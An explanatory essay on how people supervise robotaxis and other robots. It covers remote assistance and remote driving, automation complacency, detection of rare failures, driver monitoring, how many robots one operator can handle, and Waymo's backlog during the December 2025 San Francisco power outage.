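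The argument for remote driving is that a stuck car can be a hazard. If it is blocking a lane and its software can't find a way out, advice may not help, and a recovery crew could take a long time. A remote driver can move it at once, slowly enough that a mistake should do little damage. Waymo accepts part of this argument and has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, with the wheels at fixed angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. In February 2026 Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

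The argument against remote driving is that the driver steers with a delayed and incomplete view. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At the top speed Tesla permits for remote driving, the car would travel about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its own delay.

By October 2026 Tesla had reported five collisions involving cars under remote control. In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. A safety monitor was behind the wheel both times and there were no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026)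 describes the third collision, in May, when an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds two collisions from August, one with a parked SUV and one with a dumpster, both at about 1 mile an hour or less.

Network delay is unlikely to be the main cause of the last three cases, because a car at 2 miles an hour moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. The hidden stump and two tight gaps suggest that the operators couldn't see enough. The damage was minor in all three, which supports Tesla's argument for a speed limit, but cars within the limit still hit a fence and a barricade with a second person behind the wheel.

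Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Crash reports only cover collisions, so they can't show how many interventions went well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. The companies call the figures trade secrets, but Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says they withhold them because the numbers would show how far the cars are from real autonomy, according to a Wired interview cited by Futurism.

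Advice seems the safer default, because a late or missing answer usually only delays the car, and the car can still brake for a cyclist the agent hasn't noticed. But advice can still determine what the car does, as it did in Austin, where the agent never touched the steering. Calling the agent's contribution "advice" can therefore lead people to underestimate the agent's influence. The case for remote driving is stronger when a car is stuck in a dangerous place, has no passengers and has a clear path out that the operator can see.

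### When asking reduces errors

Whether asking a person makes a robot safer depends on how often the robot asks, how often it would be wrong on its own, and how often people answer wrongly. The companies don't publish these figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a robot has 10,000 encounters with other road users and asks for help in 200 (2 percent) of them. In the other 9,800, it errs 0.1 percent of the time, making 9.8 errors on average. If it decided the 200 hard cases alone, it would be wrong in 20 percent of them, adding 40 errors. A person who answers all 200 requests and is wrong 5 percent of the time makes 10 errors. Now suppose an update cuts the robot's error rate in the hard cases to 4 percent.

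| Who decides the 200 hard cases | Errors made without asking | Errors in the hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original robot | 9.8 | 40 | 49.8 |
| A person | 9.8 | 10 | 19.8 |
| The updated robot | 9.8 | 8 | 17.8 |

Asking a person removes 30 errors before the update but adds 2 after it, because the robot is now better than the person at the cases it asks about, even though the person is no worse than before. A company that keeps the same request rule after an update can therefore make its service less safe without anyone noticing, unless it also tests what the robot would have done alone.

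The calculation assumes that the robot always follows the person's answer. If it could reject half the wrong answers, wait safely in those cases and still accept all the right ones, the person's 10 errors would fall to 5 and the total to 14.8. Asking would again be better than letting the updated robot decide. Letting the robot reject advice is therefore useful if it can recognise bad advice, but it may not be able to do so for questions like the one in Austin.

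The 9.8 errors the robot makes without asking remain in every row. Making the robot ask more often can prevent some of them but still increase the total. Suppose the original robot asks in 400 cases instead of 200, and the extra requests cover half of those 9.8 errors, leaving 4.9. The person now answers 400 questions and gets 20 wrong, so the total rises from 19.8 to 24.9. This happens because the robot would have been wrong in only about 2.5 percent of the extra cases, while the person is wrong in 5 percent. More requests help only where the person is more accurate than the robot, or where the person's mistakes are less harmful.

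### When a person and a machine do worse together

In the invented example, the updated robot does better alone than the robot and person do together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of real experiments, suggests that this is common. It pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. It fell short of the better one by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically reliable.

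Adding the AI tended to help where people were better than it by themselves, but adding a person tended to hurt where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are less accurate than a system are also bad at judging when to overrule it. The combinations also lost more in tasks that involved choosing between given options, as a remote agent does when answering "Yes" or "No", than in tasks that involved creating something.

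In most of these experiments, though, the person saw the system's suggestion in every case and then made the final decision. A robotaxi decides most cases by itself and passes on only some of the hard ones, where a person is more likely to have the advantage. So although the review shows that companies can't assume an improvement just because the person and the system have different strengths, it doesn't show that remote assistance makes robotaxis worse.

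Later work is more encouraging about selective requests. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people checked whether statements were true, with or without an AI's prediction. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases this way.

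This is close to what robotaxi companies do, but it works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Checking a statement is also different from reading a street scene in a few seconds. Robotaxi companies decide how much of the car's own assessment their agents see. Showing it could help agents spot a mistake or encourage them to agree with the car.

### How requests affect the supervisor's trust

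A robot's request for help could show a supervisor where the robot is unsure, and so help her match her trust to its reliability. Frequent requests could also lower her trust, or raise it by making the robot seem careful. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) tested how trust changed among 11 students at Michigan State University. Each student supervised a simulated robot arm collecting groceries from shelves, while using a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. The arm succeeded in 96 percent of attempts at easy objects and 75 percent of attempts at objects behind an obstacle. In some trials it asked the student to take over with a joystick. When it didn't ask, the student could still interrupt it.

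After each trial, students rated their trust on an 11-point scale. The average was 7.4 after a success, 7.0 after a request, 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after the student had interrupted. People probably interrupt when they already trust the robot less, so the 6.2 average doesn't show that interrupting lowers trust.

The model Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to the ratings supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that asking for help can repair and increase trust. In the model, 92 percent of a student's trust carries over to the next trial, and each event then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A request adds 0.52 when the object is hard to reach and 0.26 when it is easy. If a student's trust is 7, a request on a hard object leaves it almost unchanged at 6.96 (0.92 × 7 + 0.52), and a request on an easy object lowers it to 6.70. A request on a hard object raises trust only if it was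 below 6.5. A failure on a hard object lowers trust from 7 to about 6.0, so asking seems useful mainly because it avoids a failure that would have reduced trust more.

A robot may also have reason to ask because its supervisor doesn't trust it enough, even when it would do better if left alone. In the experiment, the team earned 3 points if the arm succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, earned 1 if it asked for help and got nothing if the student interrupted. Without an interruption, an attempt at a hard object was worth 1.25 points on average, slightly more than a request. But if the student would interrupt more than one attempt in five, asking was better. In a second experiment, Mangalindan and Srivastava had the robot decide when to ask using estimates of each person's trust and of how well they were coping with the other task. This worked better than a baseline rule for most participants.

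The study was small and involved students and groceries, so it can't establish how robotaxi agents respond. It measured how much the students trusted the arm, but not whether that level of trust was right. In the first experiment, the arm asked for help at random, in 30 percent of hard trials and 10 percent of easy ones. Students could infer from a request that the object was probably hard to reach, but not that this particular attempt would fail. When the arm didn't ask, it could still fail, as it did in a quarter of the hard attempts it made alone. A supervisor who believes that a robot will ask whenever it needs help would overtrust it when it needs help but doesn't ask.

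## When a person watches and may intervene

Someone who watches a robot continuously can stop it even if it fails without asking for help. In partly automated cars, which rely on this human-on-the-loop arrangement, the software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. Companies testing driverless cars use the same arrangement, with a paid operator behind the wheel. But people tend to watch less well as the robot improves, so a long run of good results can make the supervisor less useful.

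### Why watching gets harder as the robot improves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they don't know how to automate and the job of checking that the automatic system works.

Supervising a robot involves long stretches in which nothing happens. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 road crossings per shift. If the robot misses a vehicle once in 1,000 crossings, the supervisor sees a miss about every ten shifts. If engineers reduce that to once in 100,000, the supervisor sees one about every 1,000 shifts, or more than four years of work. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little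 happens. She concluded that alarms have to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The person watching then turns to whatever else is at hand. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test operator was looking at her phone before the self-driving car she was supervising killed a pedestrian.

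Operators also lose skill when they only watch. Bainbridge notes that an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. He may also be unable to tell whether something is wrong with the plant or he has misjudged his own correction. When he has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

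Finally, supervisors take over late. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor alerted by an alarm has had no such preparation. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of people taking back control of automated cars, most of them in simulators, and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. Study averages ranged from under one second to almost 20. Understanding the situation takes longer than taking hold of the wheel.

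The automatic system can delay takeover further by hiding a fault. If a delivery robot has a dragging wheel, its software may steer against the drag, so the robot swerves only when the software can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers who can't provide one shouldn't build the plant if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

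### What happened in the flight simulator

Bainbridge argued from plant experience and other people's studies. A decade later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people detect an automatic system's failures. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a PC.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first experiment in detail. The 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and also pumped fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, software monitored four gauges, which showed 16 faults every ten minutes, and corrected most of them. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants that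 the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

In one group, the software's reliability never changed. For half of that group it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9. In the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 faults every ten minutes.

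A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the average detection rates as 82 percent when the software's reliability varied and 33 percent when it stayed constant. At those rates, the variable-reliability group would miss about 0.8 faults every ten minutes and the constant-reliability group about 3. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. For the last 20 minutes, the software stopped detecting faults. The constant-reliability group then improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

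Surprisingly, people in the constant group did about equally badly whether the software left them two faults to catch or seven, so the rarity of faults can't explain their poor performance. Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted that people would stop reassessing an unchanging system early on, and that changes in reliability would keep them reassessing it. With only about six people at each constant level, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the levels.

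If the explanation is right, a delivery robot whose reliability changes with the weather might keep its supervisor more alert than one that always performs the same, but only if she experiences the changes. A supervisor who has worked only on dry summer afternoons has seen constant reliability, and she may expect the same reliability on the first wet night.

In the second experiment, participants had no joystick or fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, they detected the software's failures very well, whether or not its reliability varied. So the poor monitoring depended on having other tasks that competed for attention. A company could respond by giving its supervisors no other work, but the result may not apply to a robot that rarely fails. Even the better software in these experiments missed one fault in eight, so participants who were only monitoring had something to catch every few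 minutes.

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic situation, in which the automatic system failed only once in a half-hour session. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A supervisor's early performance, for example on a test at the start of a shift, may therefore overstate how well she will do later.

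### Why people miss a larger share of rare failures

When failures are rare, a supervisor who responds sensibly to uncertain evidence will miss a larger share of them, even if she never looks away. This follows from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions.

Suppose a person is watching a robot approach a road as a van comes towards it. The robot seems to be slowing a little late, which could be the start of a failure or its normal behaviour. They need a threshold for how suspicious the scene must look before they press stop. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give a formula for the expected value of any threshold. It multiplies the value of each of the four possible outcomes (a failure caught, a failure missed, a needless intervention and a safe case left alone) by its probability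 and adds the results.

The best threshold follows from that formula. Let p be the share of cases that are failures. Lowering the threshold slightly catches a few more failures and interrupts a few more safe cases. At the best threshold, the gain from the first exactly balances the loss from the second. She should therefore intervene when

(how likely this scene is in a failure ÷ how likely it is in a safe case) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a miss)

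(1 − p)/p is 9 if one case in 10 is a failure, and 9,999 if one in 10,000 is. In the second case, she needs evidence about 1,100 times as strong before intervening, although the van and the robot look exactly the same.

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical supervisor who is good at telling failures from safe cases. Scores for how suspicious a scene looks follow a bell curve in both groups, and failures average three standard deviations higher than safe cases.

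| Share of cases that are failures | Cost of a miss, in needless interventions | Best threshold | Failures missed | Safe cases interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 94% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 1.2% |

Her eyesight and concentration are the same in every row. In the last two rows, where a miss has very serious consequences, she misses about 1.1 failures per 10,000 cases with the worse robot and about 0.23 with the better one. The better robot is 1,000 times more reliable, but it and the supervisor together still let through about a fifth as many failures. Most of the benefit is fewer needless interruptions. A company that estimated the pair's safety by assuming she would still catch 99.9 percent of failures would be overtrusting its supervisor.

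### Evidence from searches for rare targets

People's behaviour in visual search experiments broadly fits this theory. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, in which people looked for a target among other items. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did.

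*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. This shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. The average shift may be an overestimate, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few experiments made targets rarer than one in 100, and a good robot fails far less often.

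*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people disengage from the search more often when targets are rare, and miss targets while disengaged. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A company could lower a supervisor's threshold for intervening by making clear that it won't penalise needless stops, but this wouldn't help much if her mind was wandering when the robot failed.

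People can miss dangerous failures more often when they are rare, even though such failures grab attention. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) uses data from drivers who watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that called for an immediate response. In the experiment with full feedback, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4 percent of clips contained a hazard as when 50 percent did. The overall effect was smaller without feedback. In a comparison of 10 and 1 percent, the difference for the most dangerous hazards was not statistically clear.

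These clips are more like a quick glance at the road than a continuous watch, so the miss rates don't apply directly to supervisors. A supervisor's feedback is also lopsided, because each safe crossing shows her that she was right to do nothing, but she may never learn of a failure she overlooked if it caused no harm.

### When checking less is reasonable

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures without working out how often people ought to have looked. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong, so even a person who divides her attention perfectly will miss failures that begin and end between looks.

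A calculation shows how far this objection can go. Suppose a supervisor can catch a failure only in the four seconds after it starts, each look at the robot takes away one unit of her other useful work, and a missed failure loses 10,000 units. If the robot fails once every ten hours on average, each look has a 1 in 9,000 chance of catching a failure and so saves about 1.1 units on average, which makes looking just worthwhile. If the robot fails once every 1,000 hours, each look saves about 0.01 units, roughly one ninetieth of the work it takes away, so by these figures the supervisor would be right to stop looking.

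The answer changes if a missed failure could kill someone and counts as a loss of 10 million units. Each look then saves about 11 units even at one failure per 1,000 hours, so she should look every four seconds. In this example, looks at least four seconds apart are all worth the same, so either all of them are worth making or none are. Occasional glances would therefore be the wrong policy in both cases, though they may reassure a manager.

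Whether a supervisor checks enough therefore depends largely on whose interests are counted. She bears the boredom and the unfinished work, while a pedestrian bears most of the harm from a crash. Her checking could be rational for her and still be complacent once the risk to others is included.

Researchers would have to record where people look, as well as what they miss, to distinguish rational sampling from complacency. They would also have to set the failure rate, the severity of a miss and the value of the other tasks, so that they could calculate how often people should look. They could then change one of these and measure how often people look. A rational supervisor would look more often after learning that failures had become more common or more dangerous, while a complacent one would look too seldom from the start and might not adjust. Eye tracking would also identify a third group,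 people who looked straight at the failure and didn't recognise it.

The 1993 work only partly meets this standard. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so participants may have neglected the gauges partly out of obedience. But a rational participant with seven failures to catch every ten minutes should have looked at the gauges more often than one with two, and should have caught a larger share. The researchers found no such difference, though the groups were small.

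J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey provided more direct evidence in 2008 by measuring checking itself. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis participants opened. Participants opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. Moray and Inagaki could still question whether complete checking was worth the time it took.

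### What drivers do on real roads

Field studies of drivers mostly agree with the laboratory work. In 2021 Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, and at MIT reported on volunteers who drove partly automated cars for a month. By the end of the month, those using a Volvo system that kept the car in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The study had only 20 drivers and two kinds of car, but it followed the same people over time, so differences between cautious and careless drivers can't explain the change.

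Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT examined 290 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The drivers looked away from the road more before they took over than afterwards. Some of this could be reasonable, since a car that keeps its own lane leaves the driver with less to do. But they didn't compensate with longer looks at the road ahead, as a driver who was dividing their attention carefully might have done.

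An earlier MIT study, led by Lex Fridman, was more encouraging. It examined thousands of occasions when Tesla drivers took over from Autopilot and found that they generally stayed alert enough to handle difficult situations. The drivers may have learned where the system was weak and watched more closely there. Because the study looked at takeovers, however, it provides little evidence about occasions when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

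Crash investigations cover those occasions. When the regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it described 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. Most of the drivers in the crashes it analysed braked or steered too late or not at all. Five seconds is well above the average takeover time, so these drivers probably weren't watching or didn't expect to have to act. Like Tesla's reports on remote driving, though, these investigations leave out cases in which nobody crashed.

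Insurance data give a better idea of the overall effect. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. The software's help with steering may have made little difference to safety, or drivers may have offset the benefit by paying less attention. We can't tell from crash totals which explanation is right.

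Test-vehicle operators should be better at taking over than ordinary drivers, because they are trained, and are paid to expect failures. In a 2016 analysis of reports that companies testing automated cars had filed in California, Vinayak Dixit and colleagues put the operators' average reaction time at 0.83 seconds. That is about a third of the average in the pooled takeover studies, although the companies didn't all measure reaction time in the same way. Reaction times grew longer as the test cars covered more miles, which the researchers attributed to growing trust.

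Google got less reassuring results in early tests, when it let employees use an automated highway system on their commutes and filmed them. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2017 that the videos showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and sleeping at motorway speed. Google stopped developing the system and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver to supervise them.

Recent robotaxi crashes also raise the possibility that one supervisor will rely on another. Remote operators drove Tesla cars into a fence and a barricade with safety monitors on board. The monitors may have had no time to brake, or they may have assumed that the remote operator could see the obstacle and was about to stop. If they assumed this, adding a second person improved safety less than the company might have expected.

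### Giving the supervisor a turn at the controls

A company can give people something to do if their monitoring gets worse from inactivity. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this in three half-hour sessions with the flight simulation, reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Software watched the engine gauges while participants did the joystick and fuel tasks. For the first 40 minutes, participants detected few of the software's failures. In the middle of the second session, some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes before the software resumed.

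Those participants later detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. The method also worked when the researchers gave a manual turn only to participants who had been monitoring poorly. But the experiment ran for only 40 minutes after the turn, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts through an eight-hour shift.

In a separate 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that frequent changes of control caused no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. Participants switched between manual and automatic control of a task about every ten minutes, so the result doesn't show how well someone would perform after several months of automation.

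Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice in a simulator where that was impractical. An operator could practise driving a delivery robot on an empty pavement. Practising with a robotaxi in traffic would be harder to justify, since the remote driver sees less than the car's sensors do and could cause the kind of crash she is there to prevent. A simulator avoids this risk, but it can only reproduce failures that somebody has thought of.

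### Practising with failures

Bahner and colleagues also tested whether people check an automatic aid more after seeing it make mistakes. During training, some participants received a few wrong diagnoses from the aid, while the others were only told that it could make mistakes. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study measured this in a test that followed the training, and didn't establish whether the effect would last through a year of correct diagnoses.

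Knowing that people tend to miss rare hazards seems to do little by itself to help drivers notice them. In one of the experiments that Song and Wolfe analysed, half the drivers had learned this beforehand, and they missed rare hazards as often as the others.

Practice with frequent targets helps more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Signal detection theory predicts both changes if the bursts lower people's thresholds for reporting a target. In the original experiments, the effect carried over into the next stretch of rare targets, so a company would probably have to repeat the bursts.

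A company could also create failures during normal work, but Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted test cases that don't change the robot's behaviour avoid part of this problem. However, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that they helped mainly with the kinds of target planted.

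### Monitoring the supervisor

Many partly automated cars now monitor the driver with a camera that tracks the eyes and head or with sensors that detect hands on the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car warns them and may eventually slow down. A company could monitor a remote supervisor in the same way.

Trent Victor and colleagues found a serious limit to this approach on a test track in 2018. Their 76 participants supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits and told participants they were responsible for supervising it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had expected the car to deal with it by itself. A camera that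 tracks eye movements can't detect this overtrust in someone who is watching the road.

People also adapt to the warnings. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and triggered nearly 4,000 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles (19,000 kilometres) with Autopilot on. They soon learned how long they had before a warning escalated, responded just in time, often by nudging the wheel, and went back to what they had been doing. The warnings probably prevented very long lapses, because they briefly returned drivers' attention to driving. But a company that counted prompt responses as evidence of attention would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

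A warning is more useful if responding to it requires understanding the scene. For example, the system could ask a remote supervisor whether the van on the left is moving. But too many such questions would become a competing task, and competing tasks impaired monitoring in the flight simulator.

### Rest and rotation

Shorter watches are the simplest remedy. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. EU aviation rules similarly limit airport security staff, who normally review X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time before spending at least ten minutes doing something else.

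Mackworth's result covers a two-hour session with an undemanding display. Someone taking over that task doesn't need to know what the pointer did earlier, but a new supervisor may need to know that a robot has been braking late all morning. If she needs 15 minutes to get used to how the robot is behaving, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, rotating staff every 20 minutes would leave her well prepared for only the last five minutes of her shift. Overlapping shifts would solve this, but the company would have to pay two people to watch one robot during each overlap.

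## When one person supervises many robots

Companies want one person to supervise many robots, since paying two people to watch one robot defeats much of the purpose of automation. Whether this is safe depends largely on how long each robot can work without help and how much of a person's time it takes when it needs help.

### How many robots one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed an estimate that needs only these two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long one intervention takes. Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Then

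number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1 = (9 ÷ 1) + 1 = 10

While the supervisor helps one robot, the other nine run by themselves.

This is an upper limit, because ten robots would keep her busy for the whole shift and would have to need her one at a time. If two stop at once, one has to wait. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Before she can help a robot, she has to identify it, find out what has happened to it and decide what it should do. Its front camera doesn't show her what is behind it, and she may still be thinking about the last robot. Olsen and Goodrich thought that catching up with each robot's situation is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots are.

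Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

number of robots = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits a minute on average before the supervisor attends to it, the result falls from 10 to 5.5.

Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones so that real waits could be measured. The planning software came in four versions. In the most automated one, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 percent with the most automated version and by up to 67 percent with the others.

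Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. Those waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queuing behind another one. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that operators who did nothing while a drone had a problem were unaware of it, but they may have spent some of that time thinking.

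Neglect time depends partly on trust. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. Someone who overtrusts her robots should leave them alone for longer, so a company that measured neglect time by observing her could conclude that she can handle more robots.

The formula suits robots that can stop safely and wait, but not a human on the loop, who has to catch failures as they happen. If a failure must be noticed within four seconds and the supervisor needs one second to check each screen, she can check four robots in time. With ten, she checks each one only every ten seconds and catches about 40 percent of failures, even if she never tires. Baemin's limit of two or three robots per operator likewise rose only after software began to pick out the robots that needed help.

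### Staffing at robotaxi companies

According to Waymo's figures for February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles (550 kilometres) of driving per agent on duty each hour. Some vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, so fewer than 43 are driving per agent.

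Agents return to a shared pool after each request, so no agent has 43 cars of her own. Waymo told Senator Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential, although it gave both the number of agents and the size of the fleet in the same letter. None of the other six companies told him how many agents it had.

Waymo's ratio looks high next to the laboratory results. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, but those operators also planned missions or steered. A ratio means little unless we know what the person does for each robot and how often.

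In its letter to Markey, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more useful safeguard than a fixed ratio. It says it monitors in real time how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more agents, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis matters most when every agent is already working, because a company can take cars off the road faster than it can train people.

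### A staffing calculation

The companies keep their request rates secret, so the rates in this example are invented. A company has 3,000 vehicles on the road and 70 agents on duty, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

| Each vehicle asks | Requests per hour | Agents busy on average | Effect on a staff of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 3,000 | 25 | Busy 36% of the time |
| Every 30 minutes | 6,000 | 50 | Busy 71% of the time |
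| Every 10 minutes | 18,000 | 150 | Falls steadily behind |

In the last row, 300 requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer 140. If the cars stop while they wait, the backlog grows until the cars still driving send only 140 requests a minute. If each car sends another request ten minutes after its last answer, the backlog stops growing when about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars are waiting or getting help. Each request then waits about 11 minutes for an agent.

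At the lowest rate, an agent with her own 43 cars would be busy 36 percent of the time, so about 36 percent of requests would arrive while she was helping another car. If all 70 agents shared the cars in one pool, on average 45 of them would be free, and a car would almost never wait. Waymo's pool is less flexible because it matches each request with an agent certified for that type. A sudden rise in one type can therefore create a queue while other agents are free.

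The calculation also assumes that cars need help independently of one another. If 500 cars need help at the same moment, the agents can take only 70 at a time, so the last cars wait three and a half minutes. If the situation is confusing and each answer takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, they wait 14 minutes. The request rate averaged over a day would hardly change.

### The San Francisco power failure

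On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the backlog of requests to confirm crossings at dark junctions delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets. The account does not include the number of requests or how long cars waited. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had resumed normal service by Sunday evening.

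Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But small power cuts test whether agents give good answers, and do little to test whether there are enough agents. A manager who concluded from those earlier successes that the system could handle a city-wide failure would have overtrusted the company's human support, even if they judged the cars correctly.

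Afterwards Waymo began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and to continue training police and fire crews. It did not list adding agents among its immediate steps. Giving the cars better information is probably the right approach, because a company with enough agents for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. But it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions during an emergency. The effect on safety depends on how often the cars and the agents are wrong at dark junctions, and Waymo's account includes neither figure.

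Faster answers might not have cleared the streets either. Stanford CIS points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for its own answer. To clear the jam, somebody has to see the whole street and decide which car moves first.

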